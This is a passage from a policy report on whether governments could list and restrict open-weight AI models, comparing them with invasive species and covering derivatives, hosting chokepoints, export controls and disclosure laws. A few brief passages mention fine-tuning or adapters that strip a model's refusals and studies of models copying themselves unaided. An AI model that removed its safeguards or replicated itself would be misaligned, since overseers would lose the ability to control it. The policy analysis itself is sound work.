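These results suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory, and that models help more with computer work. But the laboratory trial used older models, and Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that such trials understate the risk. A trial with novices also cannot show what a trained biologist would gain.

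Reviewers would still have to guess how many people would try to use such help. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. That is equivalent to an extra chance of about one in 300 each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, the post's figure for COVID-19. The author calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists, which no test of a model can measure. The author also thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, mainly by helping outside researchers work on the danger of humans losing control of AI.

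Cybersecurity may offer the best chance of measuring the error rate of pre-release tests, because attacks are frequent. A regulator could record each model's test scores before release and then count how often investigators found the model behind real attacks. The count would miss many cases, because developers have no record of what people do with a model on a private machine.

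## How does a published model spread and change, and could a list keep up?

A published model goes through something like the stages of a species invasion, but people do most of what an animal would do for itself. They copy the file, supply the computers and decide what to use the model for. They also alter it, which causes the most trouble for a list because officials have to decide which altered versions still count as the listed model.

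### Arrival

Uploading a model to Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, makes it available in almost every country at once, whereas an inspector can turn back a shipment of snakehead fish at the port. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads within the model's first few weeks.

The 410,100 downloads do not show how many people had the model. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including automatic ones (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). One user can add many downloads, while a company that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines adds only one.

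Many animal introductions fail, so the number of attempts matters, and stopping some shipments helps even if others get through. A single upload is enough for a model to spread. The comparison still holds in that somebody usually decides to release the model, and a regulator can prevent the release until then.

Some models arrive without their developer's consent, much as mussels arrived in ballast water. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, mention a leaked model from the French company Mistral that an individual put on Hugging Face. They also look at Llama 3, which Meta gave only to people who applied and accepted its terms. When Meta turned applicants down, other users pointed them to re-uploaded copies.

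### Establishment

An established animal population sustains itself, but a model runs only while somebody has a reason to run it and supplies the computer and electricity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies of whether models can copy themselves unaided and finds that they suggest opposite answers. Neither study showed a model that kept copying itself without human help under realistic conditions.

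The computers needed to run a large open model can be expensive. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware requirements of two such models in early 2025. DeepSeek V3 needed eight specialised chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 in total, excluding the servers. Meta's largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, filled 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and needed at least 11 chips. At one byte per parameter, it filled 405 gigabytes and needed only eight. This kind of compression, called quantization, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

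People who can't afford the chips can rent them or choose a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues note that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. The cost keeps some people from running the largest models, but it would hardly stop a well-funded criminal group.

Most uploaded models attract almost no users, just as most introduced species fail to establish themselves. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, about 86% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads. But even a commercially unsuccessful model with 50 downloads may give an attacker everything they need.

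### Spread

A regulator can predict roughly where an animal might spread because it needs a suitable habitat, but a model works equally well in Norway and Nigeria, and an extra copy costs almost nothing.

Hardware limits where a model can run, much as climate limits where a species can live, but people keep extending a model's range. Once a developer publishes a large model, others compress it to run on cheaper machines and upload the results. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of such intermediaries between the original developers and ordinary users. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' work, received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for those from DeepSeek's own account.

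Many of the people who spread models don't belong to a company. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Anyone with an account can pass on a model, whereas an import law deals with a limited number of pet dealers and fish farmers.

### Persistence

An established species usually stays, but people quickly abandon models when better ones appear. Choksi and colleagues found that people kept posting comments and suggested changes on a model's page for about 43 days on average, then tended to move to the next release.

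Comments are a poor measure of use, however. TheCUBE Research reports that a small, several-year-old model for searching text had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Downloads, by contrast, overstate the use of old models, because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically, as Longpre and colleagues found. One widely used program, for example, downloads an old Meta model every time its developers run their routine tests.

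Meta's Llama models show how a model can disappear from one use and persist in another. Lambert and Brand examined the ten most used open models each month on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Meta's share of the text these models handled fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. But in February 2026, 11% of newly uploaded derivative models were still based on Llama.

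Once newer models have displaced an older one, listing the older model burdens lawful users less, because most of them already have something better. Displacement reduces the danger much less, because attackers can still use the old file.

### Harm

A model mostly does harm because somebody chooses to use it harmfully, whereas a python eats rabbits whatever its former owner intended. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps that put a simple interface on image models. People, including minors, have used these apps to make fake sexual images of others. The image model made this possible, but somebody had to build the app and somebody else had to pick a victim.

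A government can therefore punish or deter the people involved, which it can't do with a snake. This favors relying more on criminal law and less on import rules, at least for harms that courts can deal with afterwards. The argument is weaker for attacks that kill many people or that investigators can't trace.

Numbers are also a less reliable guide to harm for models than for animals. More pythons eat more raccoons, so the size of the population is a fair guide to the damage, but millions of people may use a model harmlessly while one person does great damage with it. A regulator who ranked models by downloads would spend most of their time on small search tools.

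### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descended from one another. It builds family trees from tags in which uploaders name the model they started from.

One family tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tuned models. A list that covered only Granite 3.1 and its direct descendants would miss those 128.

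Information gets lost along the way. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had documentation marked as automatically generated. The licence changed in 15% of some 320,000 links between parent and child. If every link carried an independent 15% chance of a change, the chance of at least one change over four links would be

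1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48%.

Licences usually changed from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent model's licence. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms, but derivatives often carry licences without them. Developers have therefore tried to attach rules to a model's derivatives, and many people ignored them. A government could threaten heavier penalties, but it would still have to find the people who ignored the rules.

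Laufer and colleagues also compared the tags and other descriptive data attached to related models. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that people change models quickly and in similar directions, for example by turning a general model into one that works only in English. Ancestry is therefore a weaker guide for models than for pythons, whose offspring are reliably pythons. The comparison covered only descriptions, not behaviour, so it can't show how often a dangerous ability passes from parent to child.

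Some models have more than one parent because they were made by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one. Merged models are much rarer than fine-tuned ones, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of related models.

### How many derivatives are there?

The largest family is Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model series. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. By August the count had reached 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Hugging Face's summer report as quoted by Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month.

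The figures differ so much largely because there is no agreed definition of a derivative. Lambert and Brand exclude copies merely converted to run on home computers and models with five or fewer downloads. Spam still distorted their figures for June 2024, despite the download filter. Counts based on tags omit models whose uploaders name no parent. Longpre and colleagues found the information on Hugging Face so incomplete that they paid trained annotators to research 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand, including what each one came from.

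A permit office would have the same problem on a larger scale. According to theCUBE Research, Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Constellation Research quotes 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which means Qwen gains as many derivatives every four days as there are species on the whole injurious-wildlife list.

### What could a list entry name?

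The Fish and Wildlife Service can list a species, a genus or a family, and its salamander rules also cover hybrids. An entry on a list of AI models could be a file, a model family, a developer or a measured ability.

Naming a file is the most precise option, like banning one particular snake. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from any file, and a website could check each upload's fingerprint against a list in a fraction of a second. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint, so this method catches only exact copies.

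A model family could mean either a brand or a line of descent. The brand is a poor guide to danger. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, many of them small, and Choksi and colleagues point out that models with the same brand name may differ greatly in design and training data. An entry based on descent would be closer to listing a species. It would name one model and cover everything people made from its weights, including versions released by strangers under other names.

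A rule based on descent would also have gaps. DeepSeek made the 8-billion-parameter version of R1 by training a small Llama model from Meta on R1's answers. Its weights come from Llama, but it learned its reasoning from R1, so a listing of R1 and everything made from R1's weights would not have covered it. A broader entry could include any model trained on a listed model's answers. But people post AI-generated text all over the web, and almost any new model may have been trained on some of it, so the rule would need a threshold for how much counts.

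Listing a developer is simple and would cover that developer's next model without a new decision. It would also cover every harmless model the developer makes, and it would miss other companies' adaptations of the developer's models. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. A list of Chinese developers would miss these unless it also covered models derived from theirs.

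An entry based on ability would cover any model that scored above a set level on a test of, for example, building cyberattacks, regardless of the model's name, maker or ancestry. This is the only option that refers directly to the danger, but somebody has to test each model before the rule can apply to it.

The entry would also have to specify which parts of a model it covers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the components of an AI system can be open or closed separately, and that the law should reflect this. This matters because people who fine-tune a model often publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that does nothing without the original model. An adapter that removes the safeguards from a listed model contains none of that model's weights, so a rule that covered only complete models would leave the adapter legal.

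### One listed model and four descendants

Suppose a company called Alpha publishes a model, A, that scores 62 on a test of dangerous ability. The government considers anything above 50 too dangerous and puts A on its list. Other people then make four new models, with invented scores:

- A stranger fine-tunes A to stop it refusing requests. The result, B, scores 65.
- Someone compresses B by storing each number in a quarter of the space. The result, C, scores 61.
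- A hobbyist merges B with N, an unlisted model of the same design, by averaging each pair of corresponding numbers. The result, D, scores 46.
- A small company collects B's answers to thousands of questions on the dangerous subject and trains its own unlisted model on them. The result, E, scores 54.

| What the list entry names | B (fine-tuned) | C (compressed) | D (merged) | E (trained on answers) |
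|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's exact file | No | No | No | No |
| Models that Alpha publishes | No | No | No | No |
| A and anything made from its weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, plus models trained on their answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any model that scores above 50 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two definitions cover none of the new models. The broadest definition of descent covers all four, but an uploader can hide a model's descent by leaving out the tag that names its parent. An inspector who had both A and B could often uncover the connection by comparing their numbers, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. E shares no numbers with A, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as records of the questions the company sent to B.

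The ability test misses D, which may be the right result if the merger really diluted the dangerous knowledge. But someone might bring D back above 50 with a little more fine-tuning.

Merging also raises the question of how much of A is too much. D is half B and half N. If people keep merging the result equally with unrelated models, B's share after *k* mergers is

(1/2)^*k*,

which is about 3% after five. A rule that treated merged models as the salamander rules treat hybrids would still cover one that was 3% B. A rule with a minimum share of 50% would cover D but nothing made by merging D with another unrelated model. No particular share marks the point where the danger ends, because a merged model's abilities don't rise or fall in proportion to its ingredients.

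The most workable entry probably combines descent and ability. The government would list A and everything made from its weights, then remove a descendant if its maker showed that even an altered copy stayed below the limit. It would list unrelated models such as E based on their ability. The Service reasoned similarly when it listed whole genera of salamanders.

Such a rule would cover many harmless products. Someone who fine-tuned A to answer a dentist's appointment calls would need an exemption. There is some reason to require one, since the fine-tuned model may still contain most of what made A dangerous. But if A was popular, the office could receive thousands of exemption requests.

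### Years against months

Suppose officials had started work on listing GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, the day Z.ai released it. At the pace of past wildlife listings, they would have finished as follows:

| Pace of the listing | Date of the final rule | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks from proposal, as for snakeheads | 25 August 2026 | Kimi K3 was out, and GLM-5.3 followed ten days later |
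| Median of eight and a half months from proposal | About 1 March 2027 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for months |
| Average of over three and a half years from petition | December 2029 or later | Unknown |

Even the fastest of these would have come ten weeks after people began copying the file. If the entry had named only GLM-5.2, a stronger, unlisted model from the same company would have been available by early September.

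Other developers release models at a similar pace. DeepSeek updated its larger V4 model on 13 August 2026 and released a smaller V4.1 on 10 September, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. By early December 2026, Qwen's page on Hugging Face included a fourth generation. In *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), lvwerra counted fifteen notable releases from all developers between 16 June and 14 July 2026.

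Derivatives appear even faster. At 180 to 210 a day, people would add 46,000 to 54,000 Qwen derivatives in the median time a listing takes. An office that listed models one at a time could never catch up, so the definition of a listed model would have to include its derivatives from the start.

Officials could begin earlier, when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and try to finish before an open model matches it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. A listing of median length would still end about four months after the open model caught up. A listing as fast as the snakehead ban would end about two months before then, but officials would have to describe the open model before anyone had built it.

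A list could cover models that do not yet exist if the entry named an ability. The government would go through the slow listing procedure only once, to set the test and the limit. The salamander listing already works this way for any new species that biologists discover in a listed genus. But a port inspector can often identify a salamander's genus by looking at it, while officials can't tell what a model can do until somebody has tested it. If the test comes after publication, copies are already out, so the test has to come first to be useful. The developer would then need clearance before every release, even though the law would still be called a ban list.

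The government could manage the testing only if it tested new models and not every altered version. A small office would struggle to review fifteen notable releases in four weeks, and it could not review 2,500 uploads a day. Reviewers would have to test each new model for what a capable person could turn it into, and let ordinary derivatives of an approved model through without another review. They would sometimes be wrong, and someone would make something dangerous from a model they had approved.

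## Where could a government stop a model from entering?

The injurious-wildlife law depends on ports, where importers have to declare live animals and inspectors can open the crates. Authorities can also identify and find a dealer who breaks the rules. Nobody had declared zebra mussels, so the law did little about them.

A model file crosses borders inside encrypted internet traffic, where an inspector cannot tell it from a film or a backup. Even Meta's biggest Llama model, which is 405 gigabytes when compressed, could be downloaded in about 54 minutes at one gigabit per second.

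The law also depends on having few importers, all within its reach. A dealer who orders snakes from abroad lives in the country that the snakes will enter. But when a developer in Beijing publishes weights, everyone who downloads them is an importer, and the developer may have no staff or property in the countries where those people live.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Which chokepoints are right depends on whom a government wants to stop, because a control that keeps a model out of banks may not keep criminals from using it.

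### The developer

Before a model's weights are uploaded, one organisation usually holds every copy. If a government refuses a permit at that point, neither criminals nor law-abiding users can get the model unless somebody leaks it. The main weakness is jurisdiction. A government can order a developer at home to wait, but it can only put pressure on a foreign one, for example by threatening its access to customers or chips.

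American export law has tended not to restrict published models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a rule the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025 controlled exports of certain closed weights but excluded weights that were public. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

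An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release instead. Such a review would not need to separate foreign users from domestic ones, which is nearly impossible when anyone can download the model.

### Hosting sites

A hosting site is the closest equivalent to a port. Hugging Face could hold each new model until the uploader supplied a clearance number, as customs officers hold a crate until its papers are in order. It could also take down a listed model and any models tagged as derived from it. These measures would apply to a foreign developer's models if the developer chose to publish them on an American site.

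However, a developer can publish elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site in China called ModelScope, and people can share files directly with one another. A government could order internet providers to block a foreign site, but users could get around this with a virtual private network. A takedown would probably reduce casual use and the number of new derivatives, since fewer people would come across the model, but it would hardly delay an attacker who knew what to look for.

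### Cloud providers and chips

Many users of the largest models rent computers from cloud providers instead of buying chips. A provider knows who pays for each account, and if it offers a model as a ready-made service, it can withdraw that service wherever the model's developer is based. It has much less control when a customer rents a bare machine and loads the model onto it, because providers don't normally inspect what their customers run. Users can also switch to a foreign provider, buy their own chips or choose a smaller model.

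Controlling chips is a poor way to exclude a particular model, because the same chip can run both approved and banned models. Controls on chip sales limit who can train large models or serve them to many users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that such controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

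*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that chips get too much attention in the debate and that cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools get too little. This seems right for controlling a model that is already public, but a policy that relied on cloud providers would mostly affect people willing to identify themselves.

### App stores and buyers

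Apple and Google review apps before offering them in their stores, so governments can use the stores to restrict a chatbot. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the country's privacy regulator examined how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website stayed open, and downloads resumed in April. The weights remained public, so another company could have built its own app on the same model.

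Like any buyer, a government can control what it installs. It can forbid its agencies to use a model, and it can require contractors to name the model their products run on. Contractors need to name the model because a product with an American name may run on an adapted Chinese one.

Companies could make the same demands of their suppliers. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) says that lower costs, privacy and greater control attract organisations to open-weight models, but that many don't address the risks. Purchasing rules could keep an unreliable model out of a hospital, but they don't affect criminals, who can get open-weight models without going through procurement.

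### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a control on a developer, Anthropic, though the models were hosted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This covered access by foreign citizens anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, the department cited a possible way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

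Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic said the order seemed to rest on a misunderstanding, and that the same standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to merely using a model.

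The department later let certain trusted partners use the models. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. But it also reports that Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, so the department may have lifted the controls because it had got the safeguards it wanted.

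The order took effect within hours because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the servers. If Anthropic had already published the weights, a licence requirement would not have disabled any copies. The order also did not bind Z.ai, which released the open-weight GLM-5.2 within days and advertised that any business could run it regardless of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, although Lawfare's article describes the release as the market's reply.

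### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

In July, American officials turned to models from abroad. They complained that Chinese developers had trained their models on answers from American models, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply a company on that list with goods or technology covered by export controls.

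An Entity List entry could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips, but it would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading Kimi K3. Financial sanctions could go further by prohibiting dealings with the company, though they would not remove the copies people already had. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, while the argument was still going on (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

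The proposals also had a different purpose from an injurious-wildlife listing, which concerns the harm an animal might do. A ban based on distillation would concern how the developer obtained the model's abilities, making it more like the Lacey Act's trafficking rules. It might prohibit a harmless model because it was trained by distillation, and would leave dangerous models legal if they were trained another way.

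China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) called the American accusations groundless. American technology companies also campaigned against restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with them that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open models should have to meet requirements to reduce risk. By 21 October, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the dispute had shifted to sanctions.

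### China's draft controls

China was meanwhile considering limits on what its own companies could send abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models within China. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

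The draft that appeared on 16 October was fairly lenient towards open models. It covers 23 AI technologies, some of which companies could not export at all and others only with a licence. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
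- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the limit on parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls largely don't apply to these three models because their weights are already public, and the draft exempts technology in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but it doesn't qualify for that exemption because it is a closed model.

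In answers to journalists published by 央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that new open-source releases of AI technology would also receive automatic licences, and that companies could generally proceed as soon as they reported them. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company could therefore face a closer review for installing a closed model for one customer in Singapore than for releasing an equally capable model as open source.

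Automatic licences could still matter, because officials would learn about a release beforehand and could later decide to review some applications properly. As a first step, the ministry has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, though companies judge for themselves whether the rule applies. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

The draft also bans exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. The spokesperson did not explain how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can write such code. If officials applied it to general-purpose models, it could stop some releases that the automatic licences are meant to allow.

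### Why one country's refusal protects little

New Zealand gets most of the benefit of banning a snake even if every other country admits it, because the snake would still have to cross an ocean. The United States gains somewhat less from a ban if Canada or Mexico allows the species. In both cases, the dealers who want to sell the animal and the farmers it might harm live in the same country, so one government can weigh their interests.

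A government that stops its own developer from publishing a model gets much less. Its people remain exposed if a developer anywhere else publishes an equivalent, and foreign users share any benefit of the refusal without paying for it. Let *N* be the net harm that the country would avoid if no such model became public, *q* the chance that everyone else holds back, and *D* the loss to its own industry. Refusal then pays for the country if

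*q* × *N* > *D*.

For New Zealand and the snake, *q* is close to 1. For a model, it falls with every additional developer able to publish one. Suppose that each of the others has an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the rest, and that *N* is $10 billion:

| Other developers able to publish | Chance that all of them hold back | Expected harm avoided by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $8.0 billion |
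| 3 | 51% | $5.1 billion |
| 5 | 33% | $3.3 billion |
| 10 | 11% | $1.1 billion |

If refusal costs the country's industry $2 billion, it is worthwhile when there are up to seven other developers, but not when there are eight. These figures are invented, and real developers don't decide independently. One developer's restraint might encourage the others to hold back too, or it might leave them more customers to win by publishing.

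There is some reason to expect the second response. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models helped Chinese developers, whose open-weight alternatives were close in ability and much cheaper. Sharma describes a strategy of giving weights away, selling related products and services, and profiting from customers' dependence. A developer that gives away its model can gain when a rival country restricts that country's own models, unlike a snake exporter, which loses sales in a country that bans snakes.

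Refusing a permit can still cause a delay. According to another Just Security article, export controls may do the same, but they are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere build on open models. A delay may be enough to justify a refusal on safety grounds, because it gives defenders time, like the five months they had with Claude Mythos Preview.

An agreement among the main publishing countries would raise *q*. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. This falls well short of a shared rule on publishing weights, but so few countries produce the most capable models that the two governments could raise *q* considerably by acting together.

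### What counts as a new deployment environment?

A government can't keep a file out of a country, but it might control entry to smaller settings within the country. A law could require a permit before an open-weight model enters a new deployment environment, which could be a country, a sector, a network or a class of devices.

"Entering" is least useful when it means entering a country. Nobody decides for Norway, for example, whether to admit a model, and the first download may come minutes after publication. A national permit would have to apply either to the developer before publication or to everyone who downloads the model.

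A government could more easily stop a model from entering a sector whose businesses already answer to a regulator. In the United States, software sold to diagnose or treat disease is often a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration must authorise many such devices before sale. A company that built an X-ray reader on an open-weight model would generally have to apply. The agency would review the product for its stated purpose, but would not approve the underlying model for medicine as a whole. A doctor who put the same X-ray into a general chatbot could bypass that review.

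Chinese financial regulators are drafting a somewhat similar rule for banks and insurers. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a company's risk committee would have to approve high-risk uses of AI, and the company would have to file its external model deployments with the internet regulator. The company itself would grant approval, but the government would at least know which models had entered the sector.

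The operator of a network such as a power grid's can control what goes onto its computers. The North American reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators of important grid systems to record the software installed on them, including open-source programs, and to authorise changes. A government could also require outside approval of AI models. That might keep an unreliable model out of a control room, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the same model to attack the grid from elsewhere.

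China's draft also distinguishes AI by where it operates. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that serve key information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs. This rule would protect a sensitive network by keeping its agents' core technology in the country, whereas an entry permit would control which agents could enter.

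Devices are easier to control if manufacturers already need permission to sell them. On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that it would add foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots to its Covered List, according to MOFCOM (2026). New products of these kinds cannot get the certification they need for sale. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC, lists earlier measures against foreign drones and home routers. It also describes how China responded to these and other American measures, including by tightening export controls on drone-related items and taking action against seven American companies.

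The Covered List entry depends on where a robot comes from, so an American-made robot could still run a Chinese model. A rule about models would have to cover a device's software and later updates. That could work for a robot whose manufacturer controls its software, but not for a laptop whose owner can install anything.

A government can also bar a model from the devices it owns. In February 2025, Australia ordered its national government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Such an order is fairly easy to enforce because the government manages the machines. It protects official data from one company's products but leaves everyone else free to use them.

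The most usable definition of a deployment environment is therefore a setting where an identifiable operator decides what software runs and answers to a regulator for the results. A hospital, a bank or a grid control room would qualify, but the internet or a country would not. The environment should count as new when the model's task changes in a way that could cause different harm, even if the building and computers stay the same. For example, a hospital that had used a model to book appointments would need a new permit before using it to recommend doses of medicine.

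## Which laws and proposals already put a review before publication?

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the United States makes developers get approval before publishing a model's weights. Most require developers to test their models or publish information about them. As of December 2026, a bill in the US Senate would require approval before release, and the White House already seems to review some models informally.

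Wildlife law suggests five questions to ask about any rule that requires review before publication: who has to act before a release, what happens if officials do nothing, who has to prove their case, what standard applies, and whether the rule covers open weights. The Lacey Act's ban list and New Zealand's approved list are opposites on the first three.

Not all AI rules work as ban lists or approved lists. Some only require disclosure, so a developer can release a model if it publishes certain information. Others would delay a release for a limited time while officials review the model, or let officials block a model only if a court agrees.

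### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the European Commission enforce those duties from 2 August 2026 and gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite the amount of computing, but must supply the evidence.

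The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most powerful open models, those with systemic risk, don't get the exemption.

The Commission does not approve models before release. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A recall would work for a hosted model, but for published weights it would only close the developer's own download page.

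A voluntary code of practice gives developers more detailed guidance on how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. They also worry that regulators will scrutinise closed models while equally capable open ones get little oversight.

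The Act's duties for model developers mostly don't apply to altered versions. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than that.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law covers open weights because it counts a model as deployed when others can modify or copy it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects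 how California implements the law to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

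These are all disclosure duties, and none requires a developer to wait for official approval. They also suit hosted models better than open ones, because a company can find an incident in its own service's logs but may never learn what somebody did with a downloaded copy. Annual audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in September, so a yearly audit could have missed both models before they were public.

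### The White House review

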